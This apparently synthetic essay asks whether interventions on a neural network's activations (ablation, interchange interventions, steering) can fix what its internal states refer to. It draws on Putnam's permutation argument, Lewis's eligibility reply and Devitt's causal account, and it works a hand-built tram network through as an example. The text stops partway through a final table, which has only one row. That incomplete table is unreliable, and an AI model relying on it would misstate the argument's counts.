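# Do interventions on a neural network's activations fix what its internal states refer to?

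## Interventions on activations and what it means for a network's state to refer

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives to produce a new list. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. A language model, which is a network that continues text, computes many activations between receiving "The capital of France is" and producing "Paris". Researchers can read every activation exactly. They can also overwrite an activation in the middle of a run and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. Such a change is called an intervention.

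Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, rely heavily on interventions, often to support claims about what a network represents, such as that one state stands for a city and another for the position of a piece on a board. Such a claim is partly about what the state does inside the network. But it also links the state to a particular thing outside the network, and it is less obvious that changing numbers inside could establish that link. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this worry before the field existed, arguing that any theory, however large, is true under many different assignments of things to its words.

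### Ways of changing an activation

The usual way to read a network's activations is with a probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, which is why researchers also intervene on activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

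A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a toy network that adds three numbers using three internal neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose we hypothesize that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, that L1 holds the third, and that the network then adds L3 to L1.

The crudest test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. If L1 copies the third number, then zeroing it on the input 1, 3, 5 should lower the output from 9 to 4. If zeroing or otherwise altering L2 never changes any output, L2 plays no part in the addition. The results are harder to interpret in large networks because, as Millière and Buckner point out, a single neuron often helps to encode several unrelated properties, so ablating it disturbs several things at once.

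An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation for one input with the corresponding part from another input. For example, we run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the value of L3, which should be 9. We then run it on 1, 3, 5, where L3 would ordinarily be 4, and replace that value with the 9. The hypothesis predicts an output of 14, the sum of the transplanted 9 and the original 5. One such result is only partial evidence, since the hypothesis requires the same agreement on all inputs. If the agreement is complete, the hypothesised algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The procedure is the same for language models, where it is often called activation patching. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model receives the input "The capital of Germany is" with one of its components set to the value it had on the same sentence about France, and the model outputs "Paris".

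One reason to prefer transplants to zeros is that an interchange intervention inserts only values that the component actually takes on some input, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network may never produce a zero there by itself, in which case it is hard to know what the resulting behaviour is evidence of.

Finally, steering adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers as long as the activation) to push the output in some direction. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes such an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a language model adds internally when it moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it in contexts where the model was about to output some other country. "China" became "Beijing"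 and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". But often the right capital only moved up the model's ranking of candidate words without reaching the top, and in 37% of cases the added vector had no effect.

### Vehicle, content and use

In all these experiments the researcher works with a vehicle, the physical or numerical state that represents something. What the vehicle represents is its content, and if that content is a thing or a property, it is also the vehicle's referent. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is part of the content. The standard vocabulary of interpretability blurs this distinction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network (features "are connected by weights") and sometimes a property of the things in the picture, such as a dog's head. The essay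 suggests that finding where a representation is in the network and determining what it represents are separate problems that may need different methods.

A second distinction, between a network using a state and that state referring to a particular thing, matters more here. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways scientists talk about representation by whether a state merely carries information, carries useful information in a form the system could exploit, or carries information the system actually exploits. Interventions can provide evidence of the last of these. When neuroscientists alter activity in a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain and the monkey's judgements about moving dots change, they have evidence that the animal was using that activity.

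How a system uses an internal state does not settle what that state represents, though, and the standard example is the frog. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey. They still disagree about whether its activity represents something like "frog food" or something like "small moving objects". Baker and colleagues also discuss studies in which frogs reportedly kept hunting when cardboard cutouts with a worm's general shape and movement replaced the worms. These studies narrow down which properties the frog responds to, but they don't settle the disagreement, because a frog that snaps at cardboard could be representing it wrongly as food or correctly as a small moving object.

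Jacqueline Harding's well-known 2023 criteria for representation, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, include the possibility of error. A state represents a property, relative to some task, if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do the task, and if the state could misrepresent the property. Interventions can directly test whether the system uses the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example in which what looks like a language model's record of the number of "these" is changed from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes a likelier continuation than "apples", the model was using the record. The misrepresentation criterion is more contentious, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. But it is the criterion most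 closely related to reference, since a state can only get something wrong if there is already something it is supposed to be about.

### Structural representation and isomorphism

One popular account holds that a structural representation has its content at least partly because relations among its parts mirror relations in what it represents. The best-known candidate is the rat's system of place cells. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular familiar spot, and cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the place. In several models of navigation that Williams cites, the rat's brain uses this match to find short routes.

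The exact version of "mirroring" is isomorphism. At its simplest this is a one-to-one pairing between two sets that leaves nothing out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* pairs the letters A to Z with the numbers 1 to 26, and remarks that only convenience links A with 1; any other complete pairing would do as well. Isomorphism becomes more demanding once the sets have structure and the pairing has to preserve it. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, imagines a music class in which children and their parents sit in a circle. Let I take each child to its parent, let f take each child to the child on its left, and let g take each parent to the parent on their left. The pairing preserves the seating if, for every child x,

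I(f(x)) = g(I(x)).

Stepping left among the children and then crossing to the parent leads to the same person as crossing to the parent first and then stepping left among the parents.

A match of this kind tells us very little if we may choose the relation on the second set after the fact. Shea shows that for any one-to-one pairing I between two sets and any operation f on the first, we can define a matching operation on the second by setting g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))), where I⁻¹ is the inverse pairing. This operation takes y back to the first set, applies f, and returns the result to the second set. The method always works, so the existence of *some* matching structure shows little more than that the two sets are the same size. If we fix both relations in advance, a match is a substantial fact about the two sets.

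Even a substantial match need not single out a referent, because different systems can share the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* observes that a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, so a model that fits one fits the other. There can also be more than one good pairing with the same target. In the music class, matching each child with the adult one seat to the left of its parent still preserves "left of" perfectly, although every child has the wrong adult.

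This difficulty arises for claims about language models. Williams discusses a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the similarities among a model's activations for colour words mirror the similarities among the colours, to a modest but statistically significant degree. This structural evidence fits the claim that the model represents colours. It also fits the possibility that the activations match the colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, since the way people use those words may itself mirror the colours.

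Defenders of structural representation mostly accept this but add a further condition. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that an isomorphism can help to fix content if the system uses it. Williams adds that the system's success must depend on how good the match is. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog does. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006) argues instead that structural fit yields only potential representation, and that someone's intentions or a causal mechanism determine the actual target.

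### A tram on a ring of four stops

It helps to have a case in which nothing about the mechanism is in doubt, and the simplest way to get one is to build the network by hand. (This is a real practice. Millière and Buckner describe a programming language, RASP, whose programs compile into the weights of a transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models.)

In a hypothetical example, a tram runs around a ring of four stops. An observer writes C for each stop it moves clockwise and A for each stop it moves anticlockwise, and a small network reads the string. The network has a single internal state, a number from 0 to 3, which starts at 0. Each C adds 1 and each A subtracts 1, modulo 4. The network prints p in state 0, q in state 1, r in state 2 and s in state 3.

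On the string CCA, the state goes from 0 to 1, then to 2, then back to 1, and the network prints q. If we run the network again and change the state from 2 to 3 after CC, the final A lowers it to 2 and the network prints r.

This edit is an interchange intervention, because the network reaches state 3 after CCC and the experimenter could have copied that state from there. It is also steering, with 1 as the added vector. An ablation at the same point would set the state to 0. The A would then take it to 3, and the network would print s.

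The states also match the stops in the strict sense. If we pair 0 with the stop where the tram began, 1 with the next stop clockwise, and so on around the ring, then adding 1 to the state corresponds to moving the tram one stop clockwise, and subtracting 1 corresponds to moving it one stop back. This pairing is an isomorphism, but it is not the only one.

On one view, the edit shows that the state refers to the tram's position. With the state at 3, the network behaved as it should for a tram three stops clockwise of the start, and after one step back it printed the letter for the stop where such a tram would be. Researchers often write as if they hold this view. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early paper on interchange interventions, reports characterising the "information content" of neural representations. That phrase could mean something weaker than reference, but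 it is easily read as meaning reference. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats successful interventions on Othello-GPT, a network that plays the board game Othello, as confirmation that researchers had found its representation of the board.

The rival answer is that the edit shows only how the network's states and symbols relate to one another. State 3 followed by A leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to r. On this view, the experimenter introduces the tram when describing the set-up, and the result of the edit does nothing to connect the state to the tram.

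Geiger and colleagues hold something close to the first answer. They think the causal role of an inner state can settle what it represents, provided that the network's inputs and outputs already have contents. So in the tram network, C must already stand for a clockwise step and q for a stop. They call the question of how inputs and outputs get their contents thorny and important, but they set it aside.

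## Putnam's model-theoretic argument and the dispute over "just more theory"

Putnam's argument is about how symbols get their referents, the question Geiger and colleagues set aside. It concerns words rather than network states, and it rests on an elementary fact of logic. Given any interpretation that makes a set of sentences true, we can build others that assign different referents and make the same sentences true. Putnam (1977) used this fact in *Realism and Reason* against what he called metaphysical realism. On that view, our words correspond to pieces of a world independent of our theories, so even a theory that passed every test we could devise might be false.

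### Shuffling the referents

Logicians interpret a language by choosing a domain, the collection of objects under discussion, and assigning an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. An interpretation that makes every sentence of a theory true is a model of that theory. Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013) gives a theory with three sentences: "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat". On the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its bearer, and "is a cat" applies to Ajax and Betty.

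A new interpretation replaces Ajax with Betty, Betty with Chad, and Chad with Ajax throughout. "Ajax" now names Betty, "Betty" names Chad, "Chad" names Ajax, and "is a cat" applies to Betty and Chad. All three sentences are still true. For instance, "Chad is not a cat" is true because "Chad" now names Ajax, and "is a cat" no longer applies to him.

The general recipe is the push-through construction, which Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call one of the simplest observations in model theory. Let π be any one-to-one mapping from the old domain onto a new one. If a name used to refer to the object a, it now refers to π(a). If R is a word for a relation between two objects, its new interpretation is

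R_new = {(π(a), π(b)) : (a, b) is in R_old}.

Predicates and words for operations follow the same pattern. For operations, this is Shea's method from the music class applied to a whole language at once.

Every sentence keeps its truth value. A simple sentence of the form "this bears R to that" is true on the old interpretation exactly when the two referents form a pair in R_old, which happens exactly when their images under π form a pair in R_new. "Not" and "and" preserve the match because they depend only on the truth values of the sentences they operate on. If "something is a cat" is true on the old interpretation because of an object a, it is true on the new one because of π(a). The converse also holds, since every object in the new domain is π(a) for some a in the old one. Longer sentences are built by repeating these steps, so they keep their truth values too.

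In the permutation argument, the new domain is the old one rearranged. In one of Putnam's own examples, there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and π swaps each cat with a cherry and leaves everything else alone. "Cat" now applies to cherries. "A cat is on the mat" is still true, although no cherry is on the mat, because "on" has changed as well. A cherry bears the new relation to the mat whenever its partner cat is on the mat. Because we use π to reinterpret every word, every sentence keeps its truth value. If we had reinterpreted "cat" alone, "cats purr" would have become false.

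One objection is that meaning involves more than actual truth values, since understanding "a cat is on a mat" includes knowing in which other circumstances it would be true. Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* extends the argument to meet this objection, and Abbott and Hauser (1995) summarise his construction in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*. Putnam defines a new word, "cat\*", which applies to cherries in any possible situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. It applies to cats where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks in all remaining situations. With a companion definition for "mat\*", under which actual mats\* are trees, "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the situations where "a cat is on a mat" is true. So even the full truth conditions of the sentence do not determine what its words refer to.

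The extension is less secure than the original argument. Button reports an objection by Vann McGee, who holds that a name should pick out the same object in every situation where that object exists. Shuffling the objects in each situation separately usually breaks this rule. Using one shuffle for all situations isn't straightforward either, because different situations contain different objects.

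### The Löwenheim-Skolem version

*Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980), the better-known presentation, begins with the deeper Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. The theorem applies to first-order theories, in which "all" and "some" range over individual objects and not over properties or sets of them. If such a theory has an infinite model and no more sentences than there are whole numbers, it has a model of every infinite size. This is surprising for set theory, which proves that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, yet has a model with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. In that model, calling the real numbers "uncountable" means only that the model contains no one-to-one pairing of them with the whole numbers.

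The threat here is mainly to mathematical words. In the version of the theorem that Putnam uses, the smaller model is part of the original, and each predicate still applies to the same objects as before, except those removed, so "cat" never comes to apply to a cherry. The permutation argument keeps all the objects and changes what the words apply to, and it works in a domain of three objects as well as in an infinite one. Button stresses that the arguments don't depend on sophisticated mathematics.

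Putnam argues that observation does not rule out the strange interpretations. He imagines an ideal scientific theory that agrees with every fact about observable things, including facts nobody will ever check, and shows that it has models in which words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything observable. What the theory's words for unobservable things refer to can still vary from model to model. He then repeats the construction with sensations as the only fixed data, and what "cat" and "dog" refer to varies too.

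This is also why Putnam thought metaphysical realism faced a serious problem. An ideal theory is at least consistent, so it has a model. If the world contains enough things, we can map that model onto the world and get an interpretation on which the theory is true. A realist who thinks the ideal theory might still be false has to say what is wrong with that interpretation.

### Causal theories and "metaphysical glue"

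The natural answer is that cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat". Putnam points out that the causal accounts of reference he and Saul Kripke had proposed took for granted that people could single things out in order to name them. Later philosophers tried to do without this assumption. In one version, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs in which it occurs. A problem with this version is that, for most of us, the dominant source of beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. Putnam is willing to suppose that some account like this is correct, but he denies that it helps, because putting it into our total theory "is just adding more theory".

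To see how this reply works with the cats and cherries, suppose we add the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'". On the swapped interpretation, "cats" applies to cherries, and "cause" stands for a new relation, which a cherry bears to an utterance just when its partner cat causes that utterance, so the added sentence is still true. The word "refers" has shifted in the same way, so "'cat' refers to cats" is true as well. Putnam argues that defining reference in terms of causes does not fix what words refer to unless what he calls "metaphysical glue" already attaches "causes" to one definite relation. In *Realism and Reason* he had compared the causal theorist to someone who, asked what links the sign "cow" to cows, holds up a second sign that reads "causes".

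*Models and Reality* also applies the problem to minds conceived as computers. Some cognitive psychologists supposed that the brain computes in an internal language, "mentalese", and uses it to represent the world. If so, the predicates of mentalese must apply to things outside the head. But suppose the brain's understanding of mentalese is just its program for using it. Putnam remarks that such a program "refers only to what is inside the computer", and he asks how mentalese could then refer to things outside it. This is close to the rival answer about the tram network, since the rule that C adds 1 to the state involves a symbol and a number but no tram.

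A scientific account of the brain would describe how the sense organs convert information from the environment into mentalese, and Putnam thought this might be just what causal theorists were looking for. He valued such an account as science, but argued that it would itself be part of our representation of the world and so could not explain how the representation as a whole refers to anything.

Putnam did not conclude that nobody refers to cats. He thought the mistake was to suppose that a language could have a complete pattern of use and still need an interpretation. The world does not choose an interpretation for us, he wrote: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." On his alternative view, we understand a language by mastering procedures for verifying its sentences. The swapped interpretation is then trivially unintended, because we do not intend "cat" to refer to cherries.

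### Conforming to a constraint

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) finds the conclusion so incredible that he thinks some step in the argument must be wrong. He gives the example of a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other, and so introduces a name for whoever did those things, if anyone did. This works because the rest of the detective's language already refers. Lewis uses the term "global descriptivism" for the attempt to explain our whole vocabulary in the same way, so that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory true. This rules out far too few interpretations, since almost any world can make almost any consistent theory true under some interpretation. Lewis concludes that there must be some further constraint on reference.

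Putnam answers that any such proposed constraint, C, only adds C-theory to the total theory. Lewis replies that this misunderstands what a constraint is, because an intended interpretation must conform to C itself, which is much harder than making our description of C come out true.

The swapped interpretation makes the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" true, so it satisfies the causal theory. But it violates the causal constraint, because it assigns cherries to "cat", and cherries do not cause people to say "cat". Similarly, if a club admits only people over eighteen, a younger guest does not meet the condition by carrying a card that reads "over eighteen", or by redefining the words on it. Button and Walsh say that if causation does fix reference, anyone who reinterprets the word "causation" merely misinterprets it.

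The distinction removes a general reason for thinking that nothing could fix reference. But the claim is conditional, so the distinction does not show that causation, or anything else, does fix reference.

Lewis expects some readers to find this too easy, and he attributes part of that feeling to the rules of debate. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words of that description got their referents. Repeating the first answer begs the question, and any new answer invites the same challenge, so the respondent can never win. But the respondent's account may still be true, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint they describe.

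Lewis takes another source of the feeling more seriously: the thought that language is a human convention. If we stipulate how reference works, then every constraint on reference owes its force to something we say or think, which is part of our total theory. Putnam would then be right that every constraint is more theory. Lewis concludes that we should give up the assumption that we stipulate how reference works. On his view, what we say and think determines neither what our words refer to nor how their reference is determined.

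Lewis also notices an inconsistency in Putnam's position. Putnam allows that a philosopher who believes in a non-natural power of "grasping" objects would escape the argument, and objects only that such powers are scientifically disreputable. But the claim that we grasp cats directly is itself a theory, and we can reinterpret the word "grasps" as easily as "causes". If grasping a cat with the mind could fix reference without help from the word "grasps", Lewis sees no reason why holding or seeing one could not do so too. He suggests that Putnam may have exempted believers in grasping because they deny that we stipulate the constraints on reference, but someone who believes only in natural causes can deny this as well.

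### Causal descriptivism and eligible referents

A philosopher can start with a causal constraint on reference and accidentally end up with more theory. According to causal descriptivism, my term "beech tree" refers to whatever fits a certain description, which includes being the causal source of my uses of the term. This is harmless if the rest of my language already refers, but if I explain my whole vocabulary this way, the words "causal source" are as open to reinterpretation as any others. Lewis warns causal theorists not to exchange their theory for causal descriptivism.

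Oddly, he makes the exchange himself, because he thinks that purely causal theories get some cases wrong and that descriptions mixing causal and non-causal conditions do better. So he cannot use causation as the further constraint. He turns instead to a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists in 1980 but was not one himself. On this view, some classes of things are better candidates for reference than others because of what they are like, regardless of how anyone thinks or speaks about them. Most classes are arbitrary, but a few contain things that really resemble one another, and these classes are eligible to be referents.

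For Lewis, eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less eligible still, where "grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are, roughly, either examined before some date and found green, or not so examined and blue. The most eligible properties are those that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. The correct interpretation best balances assigning eligible referents against making our total theory true. This rules out most jumbled interpretations, so a theory can once again be false.

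The swapped interpretation assigns cherries to "cat". Eligibility does not obviously forbid this, because cherries are probably about as natural a class as cats. But the interpretation also needs contrived meanings for other words. "On" has to stand for a relation that a cherry in an orchard bears to a mat when some cat is lying on the mat, and "causes" has to stand for something just as contrived. This is presumably why it matters that Lewis assesses whole interpretations rather than single words.

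Putnam found this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Button, who sets out the eligibility constraint without endorsing it, finds it mysterious what makes a property more or less elite and how we could find out, and sees no guarantee that our best theory has only one most eligible interpretation. Lewis partly conceded this last point. Quine had asked whether a word that we translate as "rabbit" might refer to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in their lives, and Lewis admitted that these are hardly less eligible than rabbits. It is also unclear whether Lewis believed the theory. *Lewis on magnetism*, a blog post, argues that it was never his considered view, against Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride, who think they have decisive evidence that it was.

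### Does the reply beg the question?

Michael Devitt had made a similar reply on behalf of causal theories in 1983, and Lewis draws on it. Devitt restates it in *On Determining Reference* (1997). Devitt argues that causal relations explain why "cat" refers to cats. If someone asks the same question about the word "cause", we can give the same kind of answer, and keep doing so for each further question. No term needs metaphysical glue. Devitt charges that dismissing the explanation of "cat" because we have not yet explained "cause" begs the question. He notes that Putnam had correctly stated the realist's position, that reference "is fixed by causation itself", and had then accused the realist of begging the question. Ernest Sosa called the result an impasse. Devitt disagrees because he thinks Putnam never answered the reply and only repeated the dismissal.

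But by 1997 Devitt no longer thought the reply was sufficient. The word "cat" is causally related to many things, including dogs. So alongside reference, which links "cat" to cats by one causal relation, we can define reference\*, which links "cat" to dogs by another. The two relations are different, but we still need a reason to care about reference and ignore reference\*.

Devitt answers that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman sees the cat Nana, has a thought that means "I love that cat", and strokes her. The thought refers to cats, which helps to explain why she stroked Nana, while the fact that it refers\* to dogs explains nothing. The same holds for beliefs of the form "if I do x, I will get y". When someone acts on such a belief and it is true, she gets what "y" refers to, but she may well not get what it refers\* to. As before, Devitt is relying on the connection between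 reference and action in the world, not on one between the words "reference" and "action".

In 2018 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raised a comparable difficulty for natural properties. We can define rival properties that stand to the natural ones roughly as grue stands to green, and a rival kind of value that theorising with them has. The challenge is to explain what makes theorising with the natural properties objectively better. Distinguishing between satisfying a theory and conforming to a constraint doesn't answer Devitt's worry or Dasgupta's. An interpretation can conform to a causal constraint or to a causal\* one, and we need some reason to think that the first has to do with reference. Devitt has at least the beginnings of a reason for causal relations. Eligibility seems harder to defend, since it is harder to say what it does besides rule out unwanted interpretations.

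Devitt reports that David Leech Anderson defends Putnam while endorsing the realist's reply, because he thinks the critics have mistaken the argument. On his reading, the real argument lies in Putnam's doubts that any causal theory of reference could be both substantive and plausible. It is a reductio, which takes the opponent's view as a premise and derives something unacceptable from it. On this reading, the words of a causal theory need not fix their own reference, but the realist must still produce a theory, and the phrase "some appropriate causal relation" is not yet one.

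Putnam's doubts come from the way we talk about causes. We pick out one factor as the cause of an event and treat the rest as background, and he argues that this choice depends on our interests. Devitt is willing to grant that, since he needs only some basis in nature for distinguishing the causal relation between "cat" and cats from the one between "cat" and dogs. He finds it plausible that there is one, but admits he has nothing interesting to say in support. He adds that if Putnam were right, the causally explained properties of psychology, economics and history would face the same problem as reference.

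The missing details are a more serious problem. Whenever a cat causes someone to say "cat", so does a feline, a mammal, and some part of a cat's surface. Devitt calls this the qua-problem and doubts that causal histories alone can solve it. The dispute about the frog in the previous section is similar, because the insect that triggers the snap is both food and a small moving object. A causal constraint can easily exclude cherries and remote galaxies, but nobody has yet shown that it can single out one of several candidates that always occur together.

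Button also reads the argument as a reductio, and observes that people often misread Putnam as embracing scepticism about meaning. On this reading, the argument targets the realist who holds that even an ideal theory might be radically false. Button argues that such a realist must also take seriously the possibility that our words have no determinate meaning, and that this possibility is incoherent. Read this way, the argument gives less reason to doubt ordinary claims that a word refers to a thing. Button and Walsh think that, for words for cats and cherries, causation makes it at least plausible that one interpretation is better than another with the same structure. They see a harder problem in mathematics, where it is unclear what could make "27" refer to the number 27. If they are right, it should be easier to say what links a network's state to a tram than what links the toy adding network's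 L3 to a number.

In a letter summarised by the University of Manchester, Lewis discusses Barry Taylor's paper "Just More Theory" and concludes that Taylor is probably right that neither side can defeat the other without circularity. He calls the result a draw and adds that most philosophical debates are likely to end in one. This retracts little of his earlier position, because his 1984 paper already held that the challenger cannot lose under the rules and that this has no bearing on who is right. The draw concerns what either side can prove to the other, which is a separate question from whether cats stand in some relation to our uses of "cat" that cherries do not.

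For claims about networks, the useful part of this dispute is the distinction itself. Suppose someone doubts that the tram network's symbol C has anything to do with clockwise steps. Adding the line "C means a clockwise step" to the documentation only gives an interpreter one more sentence to interpret. Connecting the input to a sensor on the tram, so that clockwise steps produce Cs, changes how the network is related to the tram, whether or not anyone writes a theory of it. This may still not be enough, since the sensor responds to the turning of the wheels as much as to the tram's progress around the ring. But unlike the line of documentation, the sensor is the right sort of thing to be a worldly constraint. When someone proposes that a fact about a network constrains what its states refer to, we can ask whether anything meets the constraint or whether it has only been stated.

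## What intervention results add to the structure an interpretation must satisfy

Watching a network shows us what it does, but intervening also shows us what it would do if one of its states were different. Facts about what it would do seem better suited to connecting a state with something in the world, so one might expect interventions to escape Putnam's argument. Putnam considered a version of this idea in *Models and Reality*, under the heading "Operational constraints and counterfactuals". Operational constraints are the limits that observation and measurement place on an interpretation, and a counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were the case.

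### Every possible experiment

Putnam imagines an instrument that checks once a minute whether there is a particle in a small region around its centre. Even if it runs forever, it produces no more readings than there are whole numbers. But if someone had moved it r centimetres to one side, it would have checked a different region. There is one such possible reading for every real number r, so there are more possible readings than whole numbers. Putnam builds his unintended models with a form of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem that can preserve only as many measured values as there are whole numbers. If the evidence includes every reading the instrument would have given, there may be too much of it for his construction to preserve.

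Putnam answers that nobody could know the distance r except approximately. We could know only facts of the form that if someone performed action A, described to within some tolerance, the result would fall in a certain range with a probability between a and b. If all of these limits are fractions, there are only as many such facts as there are whole numbers. Someone who knew them all would know the probability of every observable result of every possible action, but he argues that some unintended model would still agree with all of them.

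For networks, this concession covers everything we could learn from interventions. A computer stores each activation with finite precision, so an intervention can set it to only finitely many values. A complete record of the effect of every intervention on every input up to a given length would be a very large but finite table.

Putnam then argues, in what he considers a deeper point, that counterfactual observations rule out no models unless something else has already fixed what counterfactuals mean. Suppose we add counterfactuals to our theory by introducing a predicate for "would bring about". A model of the enlarged theory has to interpret this predicate along with the rest. On Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. An unintended model therefore comes with its own standard of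 likeness between worlds, and the theory's counterfactuals are true by that standard.

Lewis's distinction between satisfying a theory and conforming to a constraint applies here too. A model that gives "would" a strange meaning makes our sentences about interventions true without matching what would actually happen. If we insist on the ordinary meaning, we get facts about the tram network, such as that if its state were 3 and it read an A, it would go to state 2 and print r. But these facts concern numbers and letters, and they hold whichever stops we assign to the states.

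An experimenter who has performed an edit has seen the result and does not need the counterfactual. In Putnam's terms, the result is a registered fact. Such facts settle how observational words apply to observable things, but not how the same words apply to unobservable ones, such as whether two molecules too small to see are "touching". In a network, the observational statements are ones like "the state is 2" and "the network prints r". Researchers can read every activation, so their record of these facts is unusually complete. But "state 2 stands for this stop" is not an observational statement, and no reading of the activations records whether it is true.

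### Adding edits to the structure

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network and the edits to it as a single deterministic causal model:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are lists of activations, and Y is the output. An edit replaces one or more of these equations. For example, an ablation replaces part of f₂ with a constant. The input and the edit together determine every activation and the output, so the results of any number of interventions form a table that pairs each input and edit with an outcome. This table is another relation, so the push-through construction that Button and Walsh define for names, relations and operations applies to it unchanged.

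In the tram network, let u be the change that the letter C makes to the state, so that u(s) = s + 1 modulo 4. Let e be an edit, say "set the state to 2". An interpretation p assigns a thing p(s) to each state s. It also reads u as some operation U on those things, and e as some operation E. The interpretation fits the data if, for every state s,

p(u(s)) = U(p(s)) and p(e(s)) = E(p(s)).

Let π be any rearrangement of the things. The new interpretation assigns π(p(s)) to state s. It replaces U with the operation U\* that takes π(x) to π(U(x)) for every x, and it replaces E with E\* in the same way. Then

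π(p(u(s))) = π(U(p(s))) = U\*(π(p(s))),

so the new interpretation fits the letter C as well as the old one did. Substituting e for u gives the same result for the edit. The argument doesn't depend on what kind of change e is, so it covers ablation, interchange interventions and steering alike. An experiment with several steps, such as two letters, an edit and another letter, is a chain of these operations, and the chain fits because each step does. Performing a million more edits would only mean pushing a million more operations through.

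The operation E puts the tram at whichever stop state 2 stands for, but even on the intended interpretation, the tram doesn't move when an experimenter overwrites a number. We get E only by using p to map the edit onto the stops, so E can hardly be evidence for p.

### Counting the pairings

We can name the four stops to see which interpretations an edit can exclude. Clockwise from where the tram starts, they are Abbey, Bridge, Station and Market. The intended pairing assigns them to states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

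There are 24 ways to pair the four states with the four stops, and all of them fit the data if we can read C and A however we like. For example, one pairing puts the states and stops in alphabetical order (0 is Abbey, 1 is Bridge, 2 is Market and 3 is Station). This swaps the last two stops, but it fits if C means "go to the next name in the alphabet" (and from Station back to Abbey) and A means the opposite. When an experimenter sets the state to 3 and feeds in an A, the state becomes 2. On the alphabetical reading, the tram was at Station and has gone back one name to Market. All 24 pairings still fit after such edits.

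Now suppose that C has to mean one step clockwise and A one step anticlockwise, and that we have only seen the network read alternating strings such as CACA, which keep it in states 0 and 1. State 1 must then stand for the stop one step clockwise from whatever state 0 stands for. State 0 can stand for any of the four stops, and each choice settles state 1. The other two stops can go to states 2 and 3 in either order. That leaves 8 pairings, including the alphabetical one, because Bridge is one step clockwise from Abbey.

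Next, we set the state to 2 and feed in a C. The state becomes 3, so state 3 must stand for the stop one step clockwise from the stop for state 2. The alphabetical pairing now fails, because it assigns Market to state 2 and Station to state 3, but the stop one step clockwise from Market is Abbey. Three other pairings fail in the same way, and four remain.

So this edit excludes half of the remaining interpretations. The string CC would have excluded the same half, since ordinary inputs can bring this network to any of its states. In a large network, an input that produces a given combination of activations may be hard to find or may not exist. An edit may then be the only way to learn what the network does with those activations.

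The four surviving pairings are the intended one and its three rotations around the ring. One rotation assigns Bridge to state 0, Station to 1, Market to 2 and Abbey to 3. Under all four pairings, every C moves the tram clockwise and every A moves it back, whatever edits we make in between. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016), a paper on how much of a theory's content is structural, uses the standard result from model theory that explains this. An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's objects that preserves all of its relations. If we can define a property from those relations without naming any object, then an object has the property exactly when its image under the automorphism does. Rotating the ring preserves "one step clockwise", so no description in those terms can distinguish Abbey from Bridge, and further edits only produce more descriptions of the same kind.

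To get from 4 pairings to 1, we need to tie a particular state or symbol to a particular stop. If state 0 stands for Abbey, the clockwise relation determines the rest. It would also be enough if the printed letter p stood for Abbey and each state stood for the same stop as the letter it prints. Without that relation, when we may read C and A however we like, tying state 0 to Abbey still leaves 6 pairings, because the other three states can stand for the remaining stops in any order.

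The table shows how many pairings survive under different assumptions. For the last column, we also set the state to 2 and to 3, and follow each edit with a C in one run and an A in another.

| What we hold fixed | Alternating strings only | With the edits added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 |
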